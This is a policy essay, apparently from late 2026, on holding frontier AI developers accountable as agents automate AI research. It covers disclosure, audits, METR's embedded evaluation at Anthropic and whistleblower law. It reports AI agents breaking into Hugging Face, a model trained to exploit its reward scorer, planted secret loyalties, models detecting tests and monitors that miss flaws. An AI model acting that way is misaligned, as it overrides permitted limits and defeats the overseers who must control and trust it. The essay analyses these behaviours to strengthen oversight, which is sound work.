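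Self-improving systems can make this worse even if no one at the company is trying to cheat. Pu and colleagues point out that if a system can revise the criteria for judging its own improvement, higher scores may reflect the new criteria instead of better performance. Companies already use AI to monitor agents and to rate how much of the research is led by AI. If a new model does the rating, the figures might change because the work changed or because the new model rates differently. A company could tell the difference by having each new model rate the same set of old cases.

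Most of the March indicators also describe automation that has already happened. Agents might do everything except one essential task, such as choosing the direction of research, and the pace might be limited by the people who still do it. Handing that task to agents would barely change an average, but it could speed up progress enormously. Legislators who waited for a steep rise in the reported figures might see it too late to act.

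### What the public should see

The public needs enough information to tell who makes the decisions and whether the checks work. Regulators also need the details that explain a bad result. In the March paper, Chan and colleagues rate the division of compute and AI's role in major decisions as highly sensitive indicators. They suggest that governments could collect both confidentially and perhaps combine them into industry-wide figures.

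Combined figures protect trade secrets, but they can hide the company that matters most. If AI leads 10 per cent of the research at each of four companies and 90 per cent at a fifth, the average is 26 per cent. Voters and legislators could not tell from it that one company had almost automated its research. Each company should therefore publish its own headline figures and give regulators the details, roughly as follows.

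| Subject | For the public | For regulators only | Why keep the details back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reserved decisions | The full list, who decides, who can overrule them, and a summary of every breach | Records of individual decisions | They reveal research plans |
| Planted flaws and bad proposals | The share caught at each stage | Which ones got through, and how | They would help attackers |
| Response times | Typical and longest times, and the number of open cases | Logs of each case | They can contain customers' data and security details |
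| Automation | Levels for each type of task, and how many lines of research AI leads throughout | What those lines of research are | Rivals could copy the ideas |
| Agents' compute | A rough share of research compute, after a delay | Exact amounts and current limits | Rivals could work out the company's strategy |
| Comprehension audits | How many took place, and the grades | Full reports | They describe unreleased systems |
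| Rules for model behaviour | The full text | Details of security filters | They would help people evade the filters |

The details of planted flaws need the most protection. Developers train models partly on text from the internet, so a public account of what the monitors miss could teach a later model how to evade them. The overall share of missed flaws reveals much less, and outsiders need it to judge whether the company's oversight works.

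### Whose instructions does the system follow?

OpenAI publishes a "model spec" and Anthropic publishes a "constitution" for Claude, each setting out how the company wants its models to behave. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments should publish similar information about their own AI systems, to help keep official use of AI within the law.

For anyone concerned about concentrated power, the most important part of a document that sets out an AI system's rules is the order of priority. The system may receive conflicting instructions from its developer, the organisation that deploys it and the person using it, and any of these may conflict with the law. Davidson and colleagues warned that an army might not specify the order of priority for its robots. If the army had to publish the rules, somebody would have to decide before a crisis whether the robots should put the law or the head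 of state first, and the opposition could object to that decision.

Published rules also help people affected by everyday decisions. Suppose a benefits office instructs its system to recommend refusal whenever a document is missing. An applicant who can read that instruction can argue that it is unlawful. If the office keeps the instruction secret, she may think a caseworker considered her application and found it weak.

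Outsiders can test a system they have access to against its published rules. If a developer says its model will refuse to help anyone cancel an election, researchers can make the request a thousand times, posing in turn as a president, the developer's chief executive and an ordinary user. A difference in the answers would suggest that the model gives someone special treatment. But outsiders can't test a model the company keeps to itself, and internal models may follow different rules. Each company should therefore publish any exceptions to its published rules that it makes for internal models, and say who approved them.

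A company's published rules for an AI system don't prove that the system follows them. Someone who gave a model a secret loyalty would be unlikely to mention it in those rules. The rules would still be useful, because an investigator who found the loyalty could show that it broke them, and the company couldn't pass it off as an ordinary design choice.

### Proposals to make reporting compulsory

Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting (FRONTIER) Act in the US House of Representatives on 23 July 2026, with five cosponsors. According to Pistillo and colleagues, the bill would require companies to have safety frameworks and would give the commerce secretary emergency powers. On 29 August, Representative George Whitesides's office announced a bipartisan bill whose stated purpose is to monitor self-improving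 AI systems.

A transparency law wouldn't necessarily reveal who makes the decisions. Pistillo and colleagues find that existing and proposed laws mostly don't require specific information about handoff. They still listed the FRONTIER Act as a proposal in November. Both federal bills will lapse unless they become law before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and their supporters would then have to reintroduce them.

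California's proposals are more specific. On 18 November 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom presented a report he had commissioned from the California Government Operations Agency. According to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, it recommends that developers disclose how much compute they use to automate AI development and report critical safety incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days. It also recommends extending whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees. The Los Angeles Times' *Newsom arrives in D.C. with an AI plan* (2026) adds that companies would have to disclose more kinds of loss of control, such as the break-in at Hugging Face. Pistillo and colleagues say the agency also recommends mandatory reporting similar to Anthropic's automation levels.

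Some of the recommendations go well beyond reporting. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) describes powers to order the immediate shutdown of a model in an emergency and to cap recursive self-improvement. Wiblin, in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, explains that the state would cap it by limiting how much compute a company can use to have AI do AI research. Gillian Hadfield, who co-wrote the proposal for comprehension audits, was one of the four experts who advised on the report.

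The compute figure would be useful, but not enough on its own. If a company makes its agents twice as efficient, they can do twice as much research while the reported compute stays the same. Someone also has to decide which work counts as research. An agent that improves a coding tool might be developing a product for customers, speeding up the company's own research, or both. The company has fairly little to gain from either label while the figure is only reported, but if the state capped it, the company would gain by labeling as much of the work as possible product development. California would therefore need a clear definition of research before it imposed a cap, and some way to check how companies apply it.

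None of these recommendations is law yet. Legislators can introduce bills when they return on 7 December, and Xavier Becerra, who succeeds Newsom in January, has promised to follow through. Wiblin, who is campaigning for the plan, thinks a court challenge is more likely than Congress to stop it. He also argues that any measures to slow recursive self-improvement must be in place within nine months. California's usual timetable is slower. Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025 and it took effect the following January, so a bill on the same schedule would not take effect until January 2028. A two-thirds vote in each house can make a law take effect immediately, and Democrats hold more than two-thirds of the seats in both.

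## Who should check what the companies say?

On 5 November 2026, METR published the most extensive outside assessment of a frontier developer so far. Anthropic let METR's staff spend eleven weeks studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research, but then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Outsiders can evidently learn a lot when a company cooperates. But if the company also decides who comes in, what they see and what they may publish, the public has to trust both the company and the people it chose. A check that the company can't cancel needs a legal basis, which few current checks have.

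### What METR could see at Anthropic

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts METR's effort between 12 August and 29 October at about two and a half full-time people, or roughly half a year's work for one person. METR interviewed around 15 Anthropic employees. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's list of the other evidence it saw, which includes benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training efficiency gains, headcounts, spending on agents and staff surveys. The interviews left out particularly sensitive topics, and Anthropic withheld a few pieces of data. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) adds that METR did not have unrestricted access to the company's systems or its unreleased models.

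METR's main finding, that Anthropic's models now improve about twice as fast at well-specified tasks, relies partly on the company's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores have risen at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3. A year at Anthropic might therefore now bring 16 months or three years of progress at the old pace. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the speed-up, and guesses that AI caused about 80 per cent of it.

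Access changed these answers. According to Mowshowitz, including the newest internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. METR's view of what might hold progress back also changed several times as more detailed data arrived. Asking the staff would not have been enough. The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes informal polls in which users of the best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Even if they were right, nobody could have worked out the pace of progress from that figure.

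METR also read a confidential version of the risk report that Anthropic had published in August. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had made research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the confidential version was just below two. Anthropic considered this estimate more likely too high than too low, but wrote that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the report's indicators. The public sentence was accurate, but most readers would have imagined a speed-up well short of two, and only someone with both versions could have corrected them.

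### What Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't already public, and METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether the findings depended on the redacted material. The findings did depend on it, and according to Bot Mutiny, the redactions covered estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures, and details of forecasts and bottlenecks. METR says the public therefore has to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal.

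Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and now its responsible scaling officer, accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argues that explaining exactly what drives the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster. This concern is reasonable, especially for anyone who thinks AI is already advancing too quickly. But the best evidence of how fast self-improvement is going will often also show how to do it, so the same argument could justify hiding nearly all of that evidence.

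A second group of experts, bound to secrecy, could read the full report and say publicly whether they agreed with METR. That would protect the roadmap while giving the public a second opinion. Mowshowitz prefers the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic. Legislators could then compare the full evidence with what the company had told them.

Midway through the assessment, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between safety and making models more capable. METR had not reached any conclusion on this, so there is no sign that Anthropic was hiding a bad result. But if a company can remove a question after the work has begun, outsiders would have trouble telling whether it did so for good or bad reasons. Pistillo and colleagues conclude from the redactions and the dropped check that voluntary arrangements alone are unlikely to be enough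 in the long run.

METR has been willing to contradict its host, Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a small staff survey that offered little evidence about risk. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. Anthropic was not required to act on either finding.

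### Four kinds of checker

Four kinds of people could check a company's claims: outside evaluators, auditors the company pays, government examiners and the company's own employees. The table compares them as they usually work.

| Checker | Access | Independence | Skill | Power to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid auditor | What the contract or the law specifies, often for a few weeks | Weak if the company chooses and pays | Strong on procedures; few know frontier AI well | Can refuse to approve, which matters if a law or a customer requires approval |
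| Embedded evaluator | Broad and continuing | Takes no orders from the company, but needs its permission to stay | High | Can publish a warning |
| Government examiner | Whatever the law lets the examiner demand | Independent of the company, but not of the government | Varies; companies can pay experts far more | Can impose fines or orders, if the law allows |
| Employee | Sees the daily work without asking | Depends on the company for pay and future jobs | High in her own field | Can alert the board, a regulator or the public |

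Two checks of the same kind can differ greatly in depth. Brundage and colleagues (2026) propose four "AI assurance levels" to show these differences, from AAL-1, limited assurance, to AAL-4, very high assurance. According to Bodkin and colleagues' summary, outside auditors at AAL-2 or above get deep access for months, including the right to interview staff about how things work in practice. They examine the company's governance, risk management, security and safety processes. METR's assessment lasted nearly three months and included interviews, but it investigated how fast research was speeding up, not whether Anthropic was well run or secure.

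A less demanding standard, AEF-1 from the AI Evaluator Forum, sets minimum conditions for an evaluator's independence, access and openness, but doesn't require access to the company's code, staff or development process. Under AEF-1, an evaluator could test a finished model thoroughly and never learn who had decided to build it. Companies should have to state the level of any audit they advertise, because "independently audited" could otherwise mean either kind of audit.

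### Evaluators inside the company

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate the pace of progress, and that governments cooperate globally. He committed Anthropic to the first of these whatever its rivals did, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match that commitment.

Anthropic announced its first arrangement on 15 October. Six METR employees received company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or its own practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, but METR can dispute them in public without revealing the redacted material.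 These terms are stronger than those of the assessment published in November, which began earlier under a separate agreement.

The new terms still exclude customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture. Bank examiners would struggle to do their job if they could not ask how a bank's main product was built, and a new architecture might explain a sudden jump in an AI system's ability. How much this last exclusion matters depends largely on how narrowly Anthropic interprets "architecture".

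Anthropic has also created two lower tiers of access. Evaluators in the middle tier receive less information than METR but can publish without approval. Those in the lowest tier conduct narrow investigations and need the company's permission to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is in the lowest tier, and Anthropic says it will consider giving it more access later. Starting with limited access is a sensible way to build trust with a new partner, but it also lets the company decide which evaluators can publish without its approval.

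OpenAI has moved more slowly, as far as outsiders can tell. It says it will let third parties evaluate its models, but CNA reports that both companies had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. METR and Redwood Research did spend three weeks inside OpenAI and found vulnerabilities in the system that monitored its internal agents in July. OpenAI says it has patched those that affected production, but Bot Mutiny notes that METR has not verified this. An evaluator based permanently at OpenAI could have checked the patches.

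About 30,000 agents are at work at any one time, which is 5,000 for each of METR's six people at Anthropic. The six can't watch every agent, but they can hear things that aren't in any report. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* says that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment. If an engineer mentions over lunch that her team has stopped reading the agents' code, METR can ask to see the review records.

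The same lunches could make METR less willing to criticise. According to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*, evaluators must be independent of the developer, which rules out owning its shares or taking its funding. METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, though companies give it access and free use of their models. But one member of the team behind the November assessment had received a job offer from Anthropic and turned it down, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the work. METR also acknowledges that it could lose access in future if it criticises redactions, which might harm an organisation that studies frontier AI more than losing a fee would.

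### What bank and nuclear inspectors can do

Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to the way regulators place permanent inspectors in the largest banks. Those inspectors share METR's advantage of being there every day, but they also have legal powers that METR lacks. US bank examiners can compel a bank to hand over records, and their agencies can order it to stop an unsafe practice. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps at least two resident inspectors at each operating nuclear power plant and can order a plant to shut down. A plant's operator can't remove the inspectors, whereas Anthropic could end METR's access. The commission also limits how long an inspector stays at one site, normally to seven years, so that inspectors don't grow too close to the people they inspect.

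Examiners with strong powers may still use them too late. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks. The Federal Reserve's review concluded that its supervisors had seen the bank's weaknesses but had not made sure it fixed them quickly enough. Delay would be worse in AI, because if an examiner took three months to turn a warning into an order, the systems might by then be far more capable than the ones she had examined.

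Nuclear inspectors also have an easier subject, because engineers understand why a reactor overheats and can say which temperature is too high. A system that does AI research has no such agreed limits. Even bank regulators have left this gap, though they have long required banks to test their financial models. When they revised their guidance in 2026, they excluded generative AI and agents because these are "novel and rapidly evolving" (quoted in Bodkin and colleagues).

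A government examiner could start with questions that don't require a theory of AI. Did the company switch on the monitors it said it would? Did the person named as the decision-maker see the test results before approving the model? Did an executive have access that he told the board nobody had? An experienced bank examiner could answer these from logs and interviews, with technical help. Judging whether an AI system is safe requires rarer skills, and the government could hire evaluators like METR for that work. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments pay to build such skills outside the companies.

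### Auditors and who pays them

Several states have considered giving private auditors a formal role. An early version of California's SB 813 would have let the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models, and given the developers of certified models a defence in some lawsuits over harm. Another California bill, AB 1405, proposes a state register of AI auditors and a way for people to report auditors' misconduct. Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual audits from 2028. According to Pistillo and colleagues, the federal FRONTIER Act also aims to establish independent verification organisations.

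The White House Accord, which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026, covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary and no court can enforce it, so a company that dismissed its auditor after a bad report might be embarrassed but wouldn't have broken the law.

A company that chooses and pays its auditor can replace one who finds too much. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues, reports a two-year experiment that tested a remedy at industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. The plants normally hired their own pollution auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was above it. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the experimenters assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from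 a central fund and had others repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit, and the plants reduced their pollution.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much each one mattered. But it suggests that a company can pay for an audit without controlling it. Banks and nuclear operators also pay fees that fund much of their own supervision, but they can't choose their inspectors. Frontier developers could pay into a common fund, and a public body could choose the auditors. This would work less well while only a few organisations understand frontier AI, because assigning one of three auditors at random gives little protection if all three hope to work with the same companies. It would also be harder to check the auditors by repeating some of their work, because there is no emissions meter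 to read.

The choice of auditor matters even more if a certificate protects the company in court. If a lenient auditor certified a dangerous model, people harmed by the model might find it harder to win compensation, which would weaken another check on the company. A safer law would treat the certificate as evidence that a court could reject.

Annual audits may also be too slow. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026. An auditor who visited each January would have found all three already trained, and perhaps already used to help build a fourth. Annual visits suit things that change slowly, such as who sits on a committee or whether executives are exempt from monitoring. But an auditor would need to arrive before the company decides to use a new model in its research.

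### Employees who report wrongdoing

An employee may notice something an auditor would not think to ask about. Whistleblower protection bars her employer from punishing her for reporting it. California's SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken SB 53. They can then report to the attorney general, federal authorities or someone inside the company with the authority to act. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

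This leaves large gaps. The law doesn't cover reports to journalists, and it may not protect an engineer who works on products. California's general whistleblower law covers her if she reports a suspected violation of law to an authority, but a chief executive can gain a great deal of power legally. If she found that an internal model gave his requests priority over the company's own rules, she would have to argue that this broke a law or created a risk of mass death or enormous damage to be protected. Legislators could fix this by protecting reports of secret loyalties, hidden exemptions from monitoring and false statements to the board, even when no one is in physical danger. Advisers to Governor Newsom want to protect contractors and former employees too, which would help with another gap, since people often speak only after they leave.

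Companies can also keep people quiet in subtler ways than firing them. In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI had pressed departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise it, or risk losing shares they had already earned. This was a strong threat because OpenAI's shares make its staff rich. OpenAI dropped the terms after the report.

These protections help people who notice something wrong, and there will be fewer of them as agents take over the work. An engineer who once wrote the code that selects training data might have spotted a strange addition to it. If one agent now writes the code and another reviews it, she may see only a summary saying that the tests passed, which gives her nothing to report. The people who still understand the whole system will tend to be senior and close to the chief executive. They have more to lose by reporting a problem and may be part of it.

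Agents leave better records than employees, who forget conversations and delete messages, and an auditor can search millions of agent transcripts. Companies could also instruct agents to report suspected wrongdoing to an outside evaluator. But whoever controls an agent's training could remove that instruction or teach it an exception, and agents would surely raise many false alarms about innocent people. Records are a safer substitute for human witnesses than agents' reports are, provided that executives can't alter the records and the evaluator can read them without first asking the people under investigation.

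### Looking for a secret loyalty

Auditors looking for secret loyalties would first trace where the model's training data came from, who changed the training code, which earlier models generated or filtered the data, and whether the weights in use are the ones the recorded process produced. They would then test how the model behaves when a particular person's interests are at stake, and look inside it for signs that it treats that person differently. Since a loyalty can pass from one generation of models to the next, they would also have to examine internal models, including the ones that helped with the audit.

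Behavioural tests alone are weak. Suppose a loyalty affects the model's answer in one of every 10,000 situations. Auditors who tried 10,000 random situations would have a 37 per cent chance of missing it. If it showed in only one situation in a million, that chance would be 99 per cent. Auditors can improve these odds by choosing situations where a loyalty would matter, such as a disputed election or a vote to remove the chief executive, but a careful plotter would anticipate those too. Models also increasingly recognise when they are being tested. Pistillo and colleagues report that standard evaluations recently failed to distinguish ordinary models from some that researchers had trained to misbehave.

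Access to the training process helps auditors considerably. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to exploit errors in the system that scored its answers, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams that could examine the weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only question the model, failed. But the teams knew there was something to find, and nobody had tampered with the data to mislead them. A chief executive who trained a model to be secretly loyal to him could tamper with the data, and could use his own AI to help.

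A positive result would not prove that a model had a secret loyalty either. If one model in 100 had such a loyalty, and an audit caught 80 per cent of these but also flagged 5 per cent of honest models, only about one flagged model in seven would be disloyal. The person a flagged model seemed to favour could plausibly call the result a false alarm. Auditors would need the power to stop the model's use while they investigated, and a record of its training that nobody at the company could rewrite. For now, a clean result is modest evidence that nobody has clumsily tried to give the model a secret loyalty.

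### When the checker wants power too

Government examiners stop companies from choosing who checks them, but a government has its own interests. It may be too lenient. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* notes that the Trump administration has encouraged AI companies to police themselves. A government may also want the power for itself. An examiner who reports only to the president could tell him which company has the strongest hacking model and which executive is vulnerable to an investigation. If the president then made a deal with that company to watch his opponents, the examiner would know but might be forbidden to say so.

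Legislators can reduce this danger through the design of the office. They could give its head a fixed term that the president can't cut short without cause, require the office to publish its conclusions, and let a committee that includes the opposition see the evidence. They could also separate the power to inspect the models from the power to use them, because an examiner needs to know what a system can do but doesn't need to bring a copy of its weights back to the ministry.

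Private evaluators should stay even where government examiners exist, because the two have different conflicts of interest. METR might hesitate to criticise a company that could end its access, but it has no obvious reason to help a president. The company can't remove a government examiner, but she might hesitate to embarrass the president. If the law gave both access and the right to publish their conclusions, either could expose a fault that the other preferred to overlook. A deal between the company and the government would put pressure on the evaluator and the examiner at once. An employee could still expose the deal if enough people at the company had seen what was going on.

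## Can public awareness limit this power?

Publicity limits the power of an AI company or a government only if someone who learns of a problem can make that company or government change course. *Full Disclosure* (2007), by the public policy scholars Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil, describes how disclosure leads to change. An organisation releases information, people understand it, someone with influence reacts, and the organisation changes what it does. Fung and colleagues examined 18 disclosure policies, on subjects from mortgage lending to toxic chemicals, and concluded that disclosure works when both the readers and the organisation use the information in their everyday decisions.

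Any of these steps can fail. A company may publish only flattering figures. Readers may misunderstand the figures, or understand them but have no vote, contract or legal power to use. A company under pressure may improve its figures without improving its conduct. If each of the four steps had a 70% chance of success, independently of the others, all four would succeed about a quarter of the time.

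### What older disclosure laws achieved

In 1984 a gas leak at a chemical plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Two years later, the US Congress required factories to report how much of each listed toxic chemical they released, but did not require them to cut those releases. James Hamilton found in *Pollution as News* (1995) that publicly traded companies lost an average of $4.1 million in value on the day the first figures came out. Shameek Konar and Mark Cohen found in *Information as Regulation* (1997) that the companies whose shares fell most later cut their emissions more than others in their industries. Within about a decade, reported releases of the chemicals originally listed had fallen by almost half.

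The true fall was probably smaller. Factories only have to report a chemical if they use more than a set amount of it. Lori Bennear calculated in *What Do We Really Know?* (2008) that factories dropping below these thresholds could explain up to 40 per cent of the reported decline in Massachusetts. De Marchi and Hamilton (2006) compared companies' reports with readings from air monitors and found that large reported cuts didn't always show up in the readings. An AI company that only has to report "critical" incidents can also stay below a threshold, and outsiders have no equivalent of air monitors to check its reports.

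Disclosure can work even if customers can't leave. Bennear and Olmstead (2008) studied 517 water suppliers in Massachusetts after a federal rule required annual reports on water quality. The larger suppliers had to mail the report to every household, which cut their violations by an estimated 30 to 44 per cent. Households had no other supplier, but they could complain to officials, who could already enforce legal limits on contamination.

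People can easily give disclosure too much credit, though. Los Angeles restaurants began displaying hygiene grades in 1998, and Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie (2003) found that hospital admissions for food poisoning fell by 20 per cent. But Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader (2019) later found the same fall in nearby counties that hadn't changed their grading. The largest salmonella outbreak in California's history had hit the region shortly before, so admissions would probably have fallen anyway.

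*Seeing without Knowing* (2018), by the media scholars Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford, argues that people can see inside an algorithmic system and still be unable to hold it to account. Information may reach people who can't act on it, and they may become cynical when nothing changes. An organisation can also hide an important fact among thousands of trivial ones. Ananny and Crawford add that an algorithm is part of a larger system of people, rules and machines, which the code alone doesn't explain. A company could publish every weight of its best model without revealing whose orders take priority.

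### A letter from the people who build the systems

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed its agents' break-in at Hugging Face, employees of rival AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The short statement asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". It had 1,134 signatories on the first day (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and later reached 1,386.

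The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that the letter's signatories want the ability to slow down but don't ask anyone to do so yet, whereas Gold (2026), in *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, describes the letter as a call to slow down. Because the letter doesn't ask for an immediate slowdown, people with quite different views could sign it. Danny Sawyer of Google, for example, thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he would rather have a plan than panic.

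John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder now at Thinking Machines, signed the letter because it helps create *common knowledge*, meaning that everyone knows that everyone else knows. An engineer who worries about the pace of AI research may keep quiet if she thinks she is the only one. The letter shows both her and her managers that more than a thousand colleagues and competitors share at least some of her concern.

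Some of those managers signed the letter too, including Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Their signatures made it harder to ignore but also make it weak evidence that employees can restrain their employers. Sam Altman said the same day that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", and Anthropic welcomed the broad agreement. Meta declined to comment. The letter doesn't commit anyone to refuse work, so a company could praise it without changing anything. Employees would have more influence if they said what they would stop doing and when.

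### What publicity caused, and what merely came after it

OpenAI's disclosure led to at least one inquiry. Senator Josh Hawley began investigating the break-in in September, according to Axios's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026), and he could hardly have done so if neither company had disclosed it.

Other responses only appear to follow from the disclosure. On 30 September an official at the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection and competition agency, confirmed an inquiry into OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. But Axios's *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026) reports that the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident. *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, presents the AI Kill Switch Act, which Lieu introduced on 23 July, as a response to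 OpenAI's admission. The draft, however, is stamped 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack, so the news can't have prompted it, though it probably won the bill more attention.

OpenAI's pauses in August and September are harder to attribute. The company's own findings about its models gave it reason to stop, and it might have done so in private. No one outside OpenAI can tell whether publicity made the pauses longer or made it more embarrassing to end them early.

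The effects of publicity can also be brief. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes how Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia on 12 November, after The New York Times reported on his relationship with a woman whom US officials suspected of working for Chinese intelligence. The board had reacted to the story, but investors were alarmed by his departure, and Nvidia lost roughly $1 trillion in market value in the days that followed. President Trump lobbied the directors to bring Huang back, and he returned after eleven days.

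### What the public wants

In a September 2026 poll by AP and the research centre NORC, 64 per cent of US adults said AI was developing too fast, 27 per cent said the speed was about right and 8 per cent said it was too slow (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control. Only about half said the same about promoting technological innovation.

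People also want things that are hard to combine. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a survey of 2,051 US adults, conducted from 16 to 18 September with a margin of error of 2.5 points. Respondents leaned towards slowing AI down, and very few wanted to stop it. But most also thought the United States must develop AI faster than China. A politician could cite this survey to support either a slowdown or a race with China.

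Voters also disagree about who should oversee AI. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* describes a December 2025 poll of 1,001 registered voters, with a margin of error of 3 points. Eight in ten preferred careful development to rapid development that would keep the country ahead of rivals such as China. When asked about oversight, 28 per cent chose the technology industry, 26 per cent state governments, 24 per cent Congress and 11 per cent the president.

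In an exit poll at the November midterm elections, 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). This is weak evidence of concern about self-improving AI, because a voter angry about her electricity bill and one afraid of losing control of AI would give the same answer. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that data centres were not the most important issue for voters.

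Still, the votes on data centres show what the public can do when it has legal power. Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* cites a count of 41 local measures to restrict them in ten states, only one of which the industry defeated. Residents can see a data centre and object to it, and local officials can often refuse permission to build it. They have no such opportunity with a model that a company uses only internally, because it is out of public view and no official has to approve it. Blocking a data centre also doesn't change who controls the AI, and the company may build in another state instead.

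A new campaign group called Irreplaceable wants to halt all frontier AI development. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that the group has modelled its campaign on the 1980s movement to freeze the number of nuclear weapons. That movement filled New York's Central Park in 1982 and won a non-binding vote in the House of Representatives in 1983. The United States still began to deploy new missiles in Europe in November 1983. It agreed to remove them in a 1987 treaty, though how much the protests contributed is still debatable. Even a very large movement may take years to affect policy, and AI companies could build several generations of models in that time.

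### Why people may not react

Technical claims, such as Anthropic's public statement about how much AI had sped up its research, are easy to misread even when they are accurate. Publishing more data doesn't necessarily help, because a journalist with a day to write a story may not find the important figure in a hundred pages.

Repeated warnings can also lose their effect. From 2002 to 2011, the US government rated the threat of terrorism on a scale of five colours, and never used the lowest two. Fung and colleagues count the scale among the failures of disclosure, because people couldn't tell from it what the danger was or what to do about it. Another announcement that a model is "critical" could have the same problem. But people don't seem to have stopped worrying about AI yet. In the Fox News poll, 63 per cent were extremely or very worried about it, 7 points more than two years earlier.

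A disclosure can also serve as an advertisement. OpenAI described the break-in at Hugging Face as involving "state-of-the-art cyber capabilities", as quoted in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026). This was an admission, but customers and investors could also read it as a claim that OpenAI had the best hacking model. Two months before it began to sell shares to the public, Anthropic published its figure of 26 per cent for the research that Claude leads. Both disclosures were useful, and the companies may not have meant them as advertisements. But a company has much less incentive to publish a number that can only embarrass it, such as the share of its agents' misconduct that reviewers miss.

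Lobbying has had less success than its funding might suggest. Chow (2026) reports in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that well-funded campaign groups favouring faster AI development struggled to turn their spending into victories. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws. In 2026 Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI bill that a trade group, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, had asked him to veto.

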